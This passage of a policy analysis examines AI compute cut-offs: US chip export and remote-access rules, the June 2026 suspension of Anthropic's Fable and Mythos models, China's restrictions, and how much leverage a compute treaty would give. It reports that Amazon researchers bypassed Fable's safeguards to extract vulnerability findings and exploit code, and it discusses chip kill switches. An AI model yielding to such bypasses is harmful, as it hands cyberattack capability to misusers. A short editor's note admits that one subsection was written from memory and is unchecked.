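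Some members would be harder to exclude than others. The agreement would mean little without the two powers, so each would be about as hard to exclude as Russia is from ITER. Maravia would be closer to Switzerland's position, useful but replaceable. A state that leaves may take its chips out of inspectors' sight, which would give the other members a reason to keep Maravia that CERN did not have with Russia. But that is only a reason not to expel Maravia, since they could refuse its workloads and still inspect its chips.

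A cut-off would probably begin with new work. CERN stopped new collaborations first, and Switzerland lost access to future machines while its researchers kept computing on LUMI. By analogy, an approval authority would block Maravia's next model and leave its existing ones running, at least at first.

---

This editor's note is not part of the section. None of the supplied pages covers the International Criminal Court case, so I wrote that subsection from memory, including the attributions to the Associated Press, Microsoft and Handelsblatt. It needs to be checked against sources before publication.

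## AI access cut-offs that have already happened

Governments can cut foreigners off from AI even where no shared compute pool exists. Since 2022 the United States has restricted which countries may buy advanced AI chips, and since November 2026 it has also restricted who may rent them abroad. In June 2026 it barred foreigners from using two of the world's most capable AI models, which took both offline for everyone. China also imposes limits. The June ban caused the most alarm, but the chip rules come closer to denying a state compute based on which state it is.

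### Chips, from an export ban to limits on renting

*Sovereign by necessity?* dates the chip controls to October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. The United States later extended the controls to other countries from which buyers might pass chips on to China. Exporters need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department.

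In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration extended this approach to the whole world by sorting countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies in the top tier, including Canada, France, Germany and Japan, could import chips with few restrictions. Countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, could import almost none. Most other countries got a national quota for total processing performance, which Orrick's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items and AI Model Weights* (2025) called unprecedented. The rule also controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model.

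The rule put some American allies in the middle tier, and they objected. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, so no country reached its quota. Even so, the US government had published a ranking of nearly every country by how much AI compute it could have.

The controls on China had a large gap, because a Chinese company that could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips could rent time on them in another country. BIS moved to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters, or ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. The rule also requires licences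 for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS fears that buyers there will divert them. Many American-owned customers in those five countries are exempt.

Providers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off the customers concerned. Companies delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business after the rule came out, according to estimates by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The firm also calculates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had already reached China, roughly enough power for ten clusters of 100,000 chips. This suggests that the earlier controls failed to stop a large number of chips.

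The November rule is the closest existing parallel to denying a state pooled compute. It gives the United States a say in who uses the chips even when they are already running in a third country, and the customer's nationality matters whatever the workload. A data centre in Malaysia could train a large medical model for a Japanese hospital group, but it might need an American licence to train the same model for a group from Shanghai.

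The chip controls therefore fail one test for a safety refusal, which is whether another state with the same workload would get the same answer. It is less clear that they are meant to punish or coerce. Washington has set no terms for lifting them comparable to the nuclear deal that returned many Iranian banks to SWIFT, and they seem intended to hold back China's AI capabilities for as long as possible.

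The United States has used access to chips as a bargaining tool with friendlier countries. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that the United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China as part of a partnership that includes a planned five-gigawatt AI campus. Some of these limits may help keep chips from reaching China, which is the purpose of the export controls. But the arrangement also made the UAE's access to compute depend on its relations with another country, and an approval authority could impose the same kind of condition.

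### Nineteen days in June 2026

The June cut-off concerned AI models rather than chips. Anthropic, an American AI company, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic released Fable to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos, which had fewer, only to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems.

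Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon was a credible source for the government because it is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with compute. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both Sacks's account and Anthropic's.

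At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The department gave it 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The order did not bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. It left its other models running.

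The letter was an "is-informed" letter. BIS can use one to tell a single company that a particular export now needs a licence, without publishing the letter or consulting anyone first. Just Security notes that BIS had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this one the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

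Customers who used the models through the big cloud platforms, without a direct contract with Anthropic, also lost access at the same time. Businesses that had built the models into their daily work had to stop mid-task. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had suddenly lost access to Fable.

The government restored access in stages, and it treated the two models differently.

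| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June | Open to the public | Selected partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Approved for selected US organisations |
| 30 June | Export controls lifted | Export controls lifted |
| 1 July | Back worldwide | Available to approved US organisations, with talks on other partners continuing |

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the 26 June exemption covered the foreign employees of Anthropic and of the selected partners. It did not cover Fable. Around the same time, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. Without issuing a public order, the government had begun to influence who could use a second company's models.

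To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained an extra filter with the government's help. The company says the filter blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also rejects more harmless requests from programmers. In his letter ending the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had also agreed to look actively for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. The two sides negotiated these terms in private, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

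### Whether it was a sanction

The stated reason for the directive was that Fable's cyber safeguards had been bypassed. The directive treated a Canadian bank the same as a Russian one rather than singling out a disfavoured state, and neither country's government could have restored access by changing its policies. The controls ended after Anthropic changed the product and made security commitments, as one would expect of a safety refusal. The episode shows that a government can revoke access to AI within hours and restore it selectively, but it is not evidence of an intent to sanction anyone abroad.

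But Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on comparable models. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All the models it tested could produce the exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders also said in an open letter that the capability was already available elsewhere.

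If there was a political target, it was probably Anthropic itself. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and in March the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June directive as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. The EFF, an American digital rights group, described the directive as part of a pattern of singling out one company. This doesn't prove that the Commerce Department acted out of spite, since officials who disliked Anthropic could still have been worried about its product.

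*The Anthropic episode*, by Christakis, offers the best explanation of why the order sorted people by nationality. It argues that the government used the only legal tool readily available. Export controls can restrict what foreigners receive but provide no obvious basis for stopping Americans from using an American service at home. Other laws would have been slower or a worse fit. The president's emergency economic powers, for example, require a declared national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The paper also points to reports that the administration had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for everyone, which would make little sense if the aim had been to exclude Europeans.

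Christakis's second argument, that Americans lost the models too, is weaker. Americans lost access because Anthropic could not separate them from its other users. If it could have, the order as written would have cut off everyone except Americans. When Mythos was partially restored, US organisations also got access first, while Anthropic was still discussing access for its partners abroad. For a power company in Denmark, the effect is the same as discrimination, though a security agency might well start with the organisations it knows best.

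Concern about particular countries may have partly motivated the order. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in a set of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle* reports that some officials suspected that Chinese entities could use advanced American models to attack critical infrastructure. But the order covered every foreigner, far more people than this concern would require.

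### The defence and the criticism of the directive

Defenders of the directive point to the risk of waiting. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* argues that if officials had good reason to think foreigners could use the bypass to obtain a cyber weapon, it was prudent to stop access first and settle the technical dispute afterwards. An unnamed White House official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Christakis adds that a credible warning of this kind would have put European authorities under pressure to act too, and that restricting a model with faulty safeguards is the sort of safety enforcement Europe has long supported.

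This is a reasonable case for a short suspension, but a much weaker one for keeping the model offline for almost three weeks, because Anthropic and the government could have compared Fable with other models within days. Christakis also cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved came to see the document behind the alarm as misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities.

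In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process. But it objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It argued that no developer can currently make a model impossible to misuse, so the government could stop almost every new release by that standard. CEPA, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the American and British governments had both reviewed Fable before its release.

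Nationality was also a poor guide to who was dangerous. The order covered a French engineer protecting a hospital network but not an American criminal. Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, pointed out that Canadians could not use the models while loopholes still let China obtain the chips needed to make them.

The legal basis was doubtful too. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who sends Fable a question receives only an answer, not its weights or source code. BIS had said in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought BIS lacked this power.

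The government could reply that a user who asks a model enough questions can train a copy on the answers, a technique called distillation, so access amounts to a slow release of the technology. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exclude the version of an ordinary program that runs on a computer, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. He thinks some of the model's answers could themselves count as controlled technology if they helped someone build tools for cyberattacks, though he doubts that this would justify a ban on all foreign use.

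These arguments came too late to protect anyone's access. Anthropic complied the same evening, and one of its customers, a company with employees in Canada, did not challenge the directive in court until 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later. An operator that receives an order from a powerful government will usually obey it before contesting it, and a pool's operator would probably do the same.

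### How allied governments reacted

Allied governments mostly accepted that the security problem could be real but objected to being treated like everyone else. Two days after the directive, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The timing was awkward because the EU was preparing to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals. Regnier then challenged anyone to name a more trusted partner than Europe (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI takes centre stage at G7*).

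President Emmanuel Macron told that week's G7 meeting in France that the restrictions were a "bad thing" and in some respects "strictly nationalist", according to Grenada Chronicle. Silicon Canals reports that he and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, asked what would happen to an economy that relied on models a foreign government could switch off. Andrea Renda, a researcher at the Centre for European Policy Studies, told Fortune (2026) that the directive was "inaugurating an era" in which the United States would use its AI as a weapon against traditional allies.

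Renda's comment goes further than the evidence about motive allows, but these governments were acting rationally, because the directive showed them what the United States could do, whatever its motive. A finance ministry that depends on an American model has to plan for future disputes. Many politicians called for AI that their own countries controlled. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool compute with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Like Abecassis and colleagues, he saw a pool as protection against denial.

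AI developers elsewhere saw a chance to win customers. The day after the directive, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model, GLM-5.2, promoted as free of borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, see this and similar releases as responses to the American action. Z.ai could not have trained the model overnight, so it can only have adjusted the release's timing or advertising. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue more broadly that a government that withdraws access teaches its customers to look for other suppliers, which agrees with Farrell and Newman's warning about overusing hubs.

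### China's own limits, and its suspicion of Nvidia

China has restricted both the export of AI technology and the AI services offered at home. In 2020, as the US government was pressing for the sale of the video app TikTok, China added content-recommendation technology to its list of technologies that need an export licence. This gave the Chinese government a say over whether TikTok's Chinese owner could hand over the app's algorithm. Within China, public AI services must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, before they launch.

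Beijing also discouraged Chinese AI companies from buying Nvidia's H200 when the United States approved limited sales to China, even though the chip was better than the domestic ones available to them. Graylin and Rosenwasser explain this as a way to create demand for Chinese chips. It had the same effect on Chinese developers as a partial American ban.

China's strongest means of denying AI to other countries may be to stop its companies from releasing new open-weight models, a power it has hardly used. Many countries rely on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Beijing cannot recall copies already downloaded, so a cut-off would work slowly, much like a refusal to approve new training runs. *Sovereign by necessity?* warns that such a cut-off would expose countries that treat Chinese models as insurance against American pressure.

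China also fears being cut off. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoor" risks in the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with American export rules. The regulator noted that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry tracking features, and said American AI experts had called Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely mature. It published no evidence that the H20 contained a remote shutdown switch. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches, and argued in August that building them in would be dangerous because hackers could use them too.

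The accusation was convenient for a government that wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, so it is hard to know how worried Beijing really was. But the fear had some basis, since members of Congress were considering a bill to require location checks on exported chips, and researchers in the United States had been designing remote controls for AI hardware.

Under Plan A, China would be asked to openly accept halt software that is a more powerful version of the switch it accused Nvidia of hiding. Unlike with a secret switch, Chinese engineers could inspect the software before installation, and China would also hold a switch over American chips. Nvidia's objection would still apply, because a hacker could exploit a flaw in a declared switch just as well as in a secret one. China also could not be sure that the switch it had inspected was the only one.

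### What pooling would change

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department cut off access to AI models through one company, Anthropic. It did not need the consent of an ally, a court or Congress, and Anthropic could not appeal to another government to keep the models running. A shared compute pool could require several governments to agree before anyone lost access. A country like Canada, which had no say in the June decision, would be better off with even one vote among many.

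Under the MIRI draft, a state friendly with the United States or China could hope that country would veto a sudden shutdown, which is more protection than Anthropic's customers had. The veto would not help if an inspector refused to approve the state's next training run.

Joint decisions would also take longer, because several governments could hardly consult one another, examine the evidence and vote within 90 minutes. In the Fable case, a delay would have done little harm if Anthropic was right about the bypass, and it might have prevented the whole shutdown. But it would have given attackers more time if the bypass had been as dangerous as Sacks claimed.

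A compute pool would not override national laws. If Maravia's hospitals used an American model that ran on pooled chips, the United States could still order the model's owner to withdraw it, even if every other member of the pool objected. The hospitals would be safer with a model whose weights Maravia held itself, since they would then need only the chips, and the pool could protect their access to those.

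In one respect, pooling could make a targeted cut-off easier. The June directive hurt American customers along with everyone else because Anthropic served a vast number of people whose nationality it did not know. Rozenshtein notes that the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry. An approval authority would know which state had submitted each large workload, so it could turn away one applicant and serve the rest, as SWIFT can with its bank codes. If it refused Maravia's X-ray model, no American customer would lose anything, and the governments behind the refusal would have little reason to end it within three weeks.

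## How much harm a cut-off would do

A state that lost access to pooled compute would fall back on its outside option, which is whatever it could still do with its own chips, with chips rented elsewhere and with models it had already downloaded. The pool's leverage over that state is the gap between what the state can do inside the pool and its outside option, added up over the time it needs to find a substitute:

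L = (P₁ − O₁) + (P₂ − O₂) + … + (Pₙ − Oₙ)

Here Pₜ is the value of what the state could have done with the pool in month t, Oₜ is the value of what it can do without the pool, and n is the number of months until a substitute closes the gap.

Suppose that Maravia's hospitals and ministries get 100 units of value a month from the pool. After a cut-off, they manage 40 units in the first month and 10 more in each month after that. Maravia loses 60, 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 units, a total of 210, or about two months' worth of access. If it had no chips of its own and had to wait two years for a new data centre, it would lose 2,400 units from the same cut-off, more than eleven times as much.

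The formula leaves out lasting damage, such as a company that moves abroad during the outage and never returns. It also assumes that a substitute eventually arrives, which may be wrong if the agreement forbids one.

### Compute compared with payment messaging

A bank cannot replace SWIFT on its own, however much it spends, because a payment message is useful only if the other bank receives and trusts it. Replacing lost compute does not require foreign partners to switch systems, since a thousand H100s in Maravia can do the same work as a thousand in the pool. The difficulty is getting the chips, because TSMC makes almost every leading one, according to Stanford HAI (2026).

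How long a cut-off lasts therefore depends on different things for payments and for compute. Russian firms that traded with China suffered little measurable harm from the SWIFT disconnections once both sides could settle in renminbi, because one large partner had made the switch with them. A state without compute needs someone to sell it machines or rent it spare ones.

Compute also differs from payment messaging in what a state can store. A trained model is a file that its owner can copy and keep, whereas nobody can stockpile next year's payment messages. A state that loses training time can still use the models it has. Its X-ray model, for example, reads X-rays as well as before, and the harm builds up only as other countries train better models. Losing the capacity to run models most resembles a bank's disconnection from SWIFT, because the harm is immediate and the stored file is useless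 until the state finds chips to run it on.

How quickly a member suffers from losing access to training depends on what the pool is for. In a joint project that keeps building stronger models, an excluded member falls further behind every month. The MIRI draft, by contrast, is meant to stop models from getting stronger. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already passed its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of these, and the draft accepts that nobody can stop people from using them. A state refused permission to train a new general-purpose model would therefore lose little, because it could probably download a better one than the limit would have let it train. Refusal would hurt more where no existing model meets the need, such as for a language that few people speak or a disease common only in Maravia.

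### Sixteen chips under the MIRI draft

The earlier estimate that 16 H100s, the most the draft leaves unmonitored in one cluster, need four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP assumed a 16-bit number format. With 8-bit numbers, an H100 runs twice as fast, at about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Scher and colleagues assume that a developer achieves half of this peak, which they call realistic but optimistic. The arithmetic is then:

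- Speed of the cluster: 16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second
- Time to 10²² FLOP: 10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days
- Time to 10²⁴ FLOP: one hundred times as long, or about two years

The draft counts either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot make a run look smaller by choosing 8-bit numbers.

Under the MIRI draft, a member with approval may train a new model with up to 10²⁴ FLOP and retrain one that predates the agreement with up to 10²³. Without approval, both kinds of run must stay below 10²². Refusal therefore cuts a member's largest lawful new run by 99% and its largest lawful retraining run by 90%. A state under an ordinary export ban could try to buy chips from another seller, but the MIRI draft applies the same rules to every large cluster a state might buy. The agreement that makes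 the shared pool valuable thus also limits the alternatives to it, and a state refused approval loses most of its training capacity unless it breaks the agreement.

A government could easily defy a refusal for a small training run. Maravia's X-ray model, at 5 × 10²² FLOP, would take about 37 days to train on 16 chips. The draft lets Maravia own that many chips without inspection, but not use them for this run. Scher and colleagues accept that people could reach the lower threshold on undeclared hardware. So a refusal affects a government's permission to train a small model more than its ability to do so. It does the most harm to governments that obey the rules, which gives them a reason to stop obeying.

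Maravia could also lawfully get around the refusal by retraining an existing open model on its X-rays with less than 10²² FLOP. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a small chunk of text or image), so a model with 30 billion parameters could learn from about 56 billion tokens before reaching the limit. That is generous for a specialised medical task and may well be enough, although a purpose-built model might still perform better.

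The draft treats running models more leniently than training them. But an order to switch off chips whose use the technical body cannot verify would harm a health service far more than a refused training run would.

Small clusters would then be a partial fallback. A hundred hospitals could each run a model on their own 16 chips, because answering one hospital's questions does not require the chips at another. Large training runs are much harder to divide this way. The draft also forbids states from splitting up an existing large cluster to escape monitoring, so the hospitals would need to have bought their small clusters separately, preferably before the dispute.

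### Chips at home and chips abroad

A government with chips on its own soil could run the refused job without consent, and it would lose no capacity in the first week unless the chips contained a working off-switch. It would instead risk sanctions and Protective Actions. Consolidation increases this risk because the government's opponents would know the location of every large cluster. Scher and colleagues consider it an advantage that large declared sites are easier to watch and to strike, and members promise not to treat a measured strike as a provocation.

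If nobody attacked, the harm would come slowly, through the lack of new chips. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents and finds that it has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a state that held 1% of the total and could buy no more chips would hold 0.3% after one year and less than 0.1% after two, even if none of its chips failed. A treaty that capped chip production would slow this decline because the other members would add fewer chips.

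A state that relies on chips abroad cannot seize them if it is cut off. Its workloads stop when the operator closes its account, and it must then rent whatever it can from someone else. There are few other large providers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All five are American, so a US government order could close most of the market to that state at once.

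Statistics on where chips are located are a poor guide to who a cut-off would harm. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, point out that many large systems are available remotely, so their location does not determine who uses them. A country may have leased all of its huge data centre to foreign companies, and a country with no such data centre may still run its tax office on rented machines. A government could seize a foreign-owned data centre on its territory, but it would probably lose the owner's engineers, software and spare parts at once.

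States can also retaliate against a cut-off if they control something the other side needs. The Netherlands has ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. From 2022 to 2024, the United States pressed the Dutch to restrict ASML's sales to China. Dylan interviewed former American and Dutch officials about these talks for *Challenges to Chokepoints*, and none of the Americans named Dutch retaliation as a reason for holding back. ASML depends on American parts and software, so a Dutch embargo would have hurt the Netherlands at least as badly as the United States. Dylan concludes that a middle power needs an asset its opponent cannot easily replace, must lose less than its opponent from a stoppage, and must be able to survive escalation long enough to matter. If the Netherlands does not meet these conditions with ASML, few states could deter a cut-off by threatening one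 of their own.

### Substitutes available in 2026

The most obvious substitute is another country's compute. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States, about 10% to China (including the chips China makes itself), and the remaining 18% to all other countries. A state cut off by the United States alone could turn to China or to a middle power with spare capacity. If the United States and China acted together, as they would on the MIRI draft's Executive Council, the state would have to turn to those other countries, whose governments might fear being cut off too.

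China makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, will produce 1.5 million in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's own output, which will equal 23 million H100s. Huawei's main obstacle is the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor. It has relied on stocks of foreign-made memory, which Epoch AI expects it to use up this year. With Chinese memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Half of Huawei's chips this year use slower memory and suit the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's request, so they would replace lost inference capacity better than lost training capacity.

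Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's large site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the capacity of the largest American site.

These percentages matter much less to Maravia, which needs 64 chips, than to a state that wants to compete with American laboratories. If Huawei's production were spread evenly over the year, it would make that many chips in under an hour. A small state's main difficulty is getting Beijing to help. If China had signed the same agreement, its exports would need the same approval, and Maravia would lose this source just when it needed it.

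Smuggling is the other way to get chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's. The estimate combines two methods, one based on reported diversions outside China and the other on the number of dealers inside it. Their medians are fairly close, at about 530,000 and 700,000, but the plausible range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Trade records add some support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

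A single black-market deal could be enough to evade the MIRI limits. One Chinese dealer described an order of 2,000 chips. If they were H100s, they could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than six days at the speed assumed above. But these smugglers relied on officials mostly losing track of chips after the sale. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site, so a state could probably obtain fewer chips after the treaty took effect than smugglers supply now. Chips that disappeared before then would still be available.

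Open-weight models are the best substitute for most everyday purposes. Abecassis and colleagues estimated that, as of late 2025, these models trailed the leading closed models by about three months for some abilities and more than six months overall. A lag of that length makes very little difference to a ministry that uses a model to draft letters.

The gap is larger for defending computer networks. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports a joint British and American test from July 2026 of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models finished it six or seven times. In another test, with 41 recent flaws in browser software, K3 never gained full control, while the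 best closed models did so about 20 times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would see a smaller gap. But a state cut off from the closed models would also lose any special access it had as a trusted defender.

Size also limits this substitute. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up about 1.4 terabytes, slightly more than the combined memory of 16 H100s. Sixteen H200s, later Nvidia chips with the same speed and more memory, could hold the model but serve only a limited number of people. A state can therefore download a very good model for free and still lack the chips to offer it to its whole civil service.

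### Is the chokepoint weakening?

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips no longer give a government lasting control over AI. Smugglers get around export controls, better algorithms achieve more with the same hardware, and much of the economic benefit comes from smaller, widely used models. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, had fewer advanced chips than its American rivals but released a competitive model at a much lower price.

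The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) takes the opposite view of China's position, arguing that its shortage will get worse because Chinese demand for compute is growing exponentially. CFR deliberately tested its argument against a high estimate of Huawei's production, assuming the company would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate at the time. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about that many. Even so, Huawei's output remains below 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, much as CFR predicted, because Nvidia's production grew as well. Dylan similarly expects ASML to become a tighter bottleneck as demand for compute rises. According to Epoch AI, capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, and most AI compute probably does not go to the leading laboratories. A shortage would therefore affect many users besides the leading AI developers.

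The two sides are largely measuring different things. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any fixed task, so a state cut off from the pool can do more on its own. But they also help the pool's members, who have more chips to apply them to. A state that wants one particular model is therefore getting harder to coerce, but this isn't true of a state that wants to keep up with the frontier. Like the frontier race, growing use of AI makes a cut-off more harmful, because a sudden loss of inference does more damage as hospitals and tax offices rely more on running models every day.

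Maravia's X-ray model belongs with the fixed tasks. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 5 × 10²² FLOP today will take less than 10²² in about 18 months. Maravia could then train it without asking anyone, if the threshold had not moved. So n in the leverage formula would be about 18 for this model. The more the MIRI draft's restrictions on efficiency research slowed this decline, the longer Maravia would have to wait, and the more leverage a rival would have by refusing to sign.

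## Whether the risk of being cut off would keep states from joining

Before signing a compute treaty, Maravia's government would have to decide whether the benefits of access were worth the risk of being cut off. If many governments decided against joining, their chips would stay outside the pool, unsupervised. A pool that members could easily use as a weapon might therefore fail at its main purpose, supervising chips, before anyone had misused it.

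### The joining threshold

Let B be what a state gains if it joins and keeps access, C what it gains if it joins and then loses access, and A what it gains by staying out. If the chance of a cut-off is p, joining brings (1 − p) × B + p × C on average. Joining is the better choice when this exceeds A, which happens when:

p < (B − A) ÷ (B − C)

Suppose Maravia values lasting access at 100, staying out at 60, and joining but later being cut off at 10. It should then join if it thinks the chance of a cut-off is below 40 ÷ 90, or about 44%, so a moderate fear of exclusion would not keep it out.

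These values are invented, but their order matters. C is lower than A because a member that loses access has already moved its chips to declared sites, let its hospitals depend on the pool and perhaps neglected other suppliers. If it could immediately return to an outsider's position, C would equal A, the threshold would be 100%, and Maravia would risk nothing by joining. Under home inspection, a member keeps its chips and can still run existing models, so C may not be far below A. A member that rents everything from a facility abroad could end up much worse off than if it had never joined.

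In the formula, p is the share of the treaty's term that Maravia should expect to spend without access. Using the chance that it is ever cut off would overestimate p. Suppose the treaty lasts ten years and each year begins with a 5% risk of a permanent cut-off. Maravia then has a 40% chance of losing access at some point, but if that happened at the start of the ninth year, it would lose only two years of access. On average, it would have access for 7.6 of the ten years, so p is about 24%, well below the 44% threshold. The annual risk would have to reach about 11% before staying out became the better choice.

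On the other hand, a cut-off would probably come during a war or a serious quarrel, when a state needs its computers most, which lowers C. Even without fear of a cut-off, small states have a reason to stay out. If the treaty stops the large powers from building dangerous AI, Maravia benefits whether it joins or not, which raises A.

Members can raise the threshold by making it worse to stay out. If they refuse to sell chips to non-members and A falls from 60 to 20, the threshold rises to 80 ÷ 90, or 89%. Maravia should then join even if it thinks a cut-off is more likely than not. The coalition that the MIRI Technical Governance Team describes would apply this kind of pressure, which could easily outweigh the fear of being cut off without making a cut-off any less likely.

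### What a reluctant member is worth

A state that joins under pressure still declares its sites and lets inspectors in. If the treaty's purpose is to prevent large secret training runs, this may be most of what the other members need. But such a state also has good reasons to hide some chips, stay in touch with smugglers and look for a chance to leave the treaty.

Suppose Maravia puts the chance of a cut-off at 60%. Membership is then worth 46 to it on average, which is better than the 20 it would get by staying out while members kept chips from non-members, but worse than the 60 it would get if non-members could buy them. If the United States and China fell out and one of them started selling to non-members, Maravia would want to leave. A neighbour that put the risk at 30% would value membership at 73 and would want to stay in either case. An observer could not tell from an official list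 of members which of the two might leave.

Under the MIRI draft, a state that withdraws has to give up its large clusters. This would keep some reluctant members from leaving. It would also lower C, because a member that lost access could not withdraw and keep its chips, and this would deter some states from joining.

Pressure can also fail completely. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and tightened their controls. India had refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considered discriminatory because it let five states keep nuclear weapons. It went without most foreign nuclear trade for over three decades, built its own reactors and still had not signed when the suppliers gave it an exemption in 2008. The case shows that a large country with its own engineers can live with a low A for a long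 time, though few states will want forbidden AI as badly as India wanted the bomb.

### A model of coercion and fragmentation

The joining threshold applies to one state's decision in isolation. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) examines what happens when many governments protect themselves at once. Its basic model has one dominant power, called the hegemon, and many other countries with identical economies. Banks in these countries combine a global financial service, which the hegemon controls, with a domestic one. Both services work better the more banks use them, but only use at home improves the domestic service, while use in any country improves the global one.

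Events happen in a fixed order:

1. Each government taxes, subsidises or restricts the services that its own banks use.
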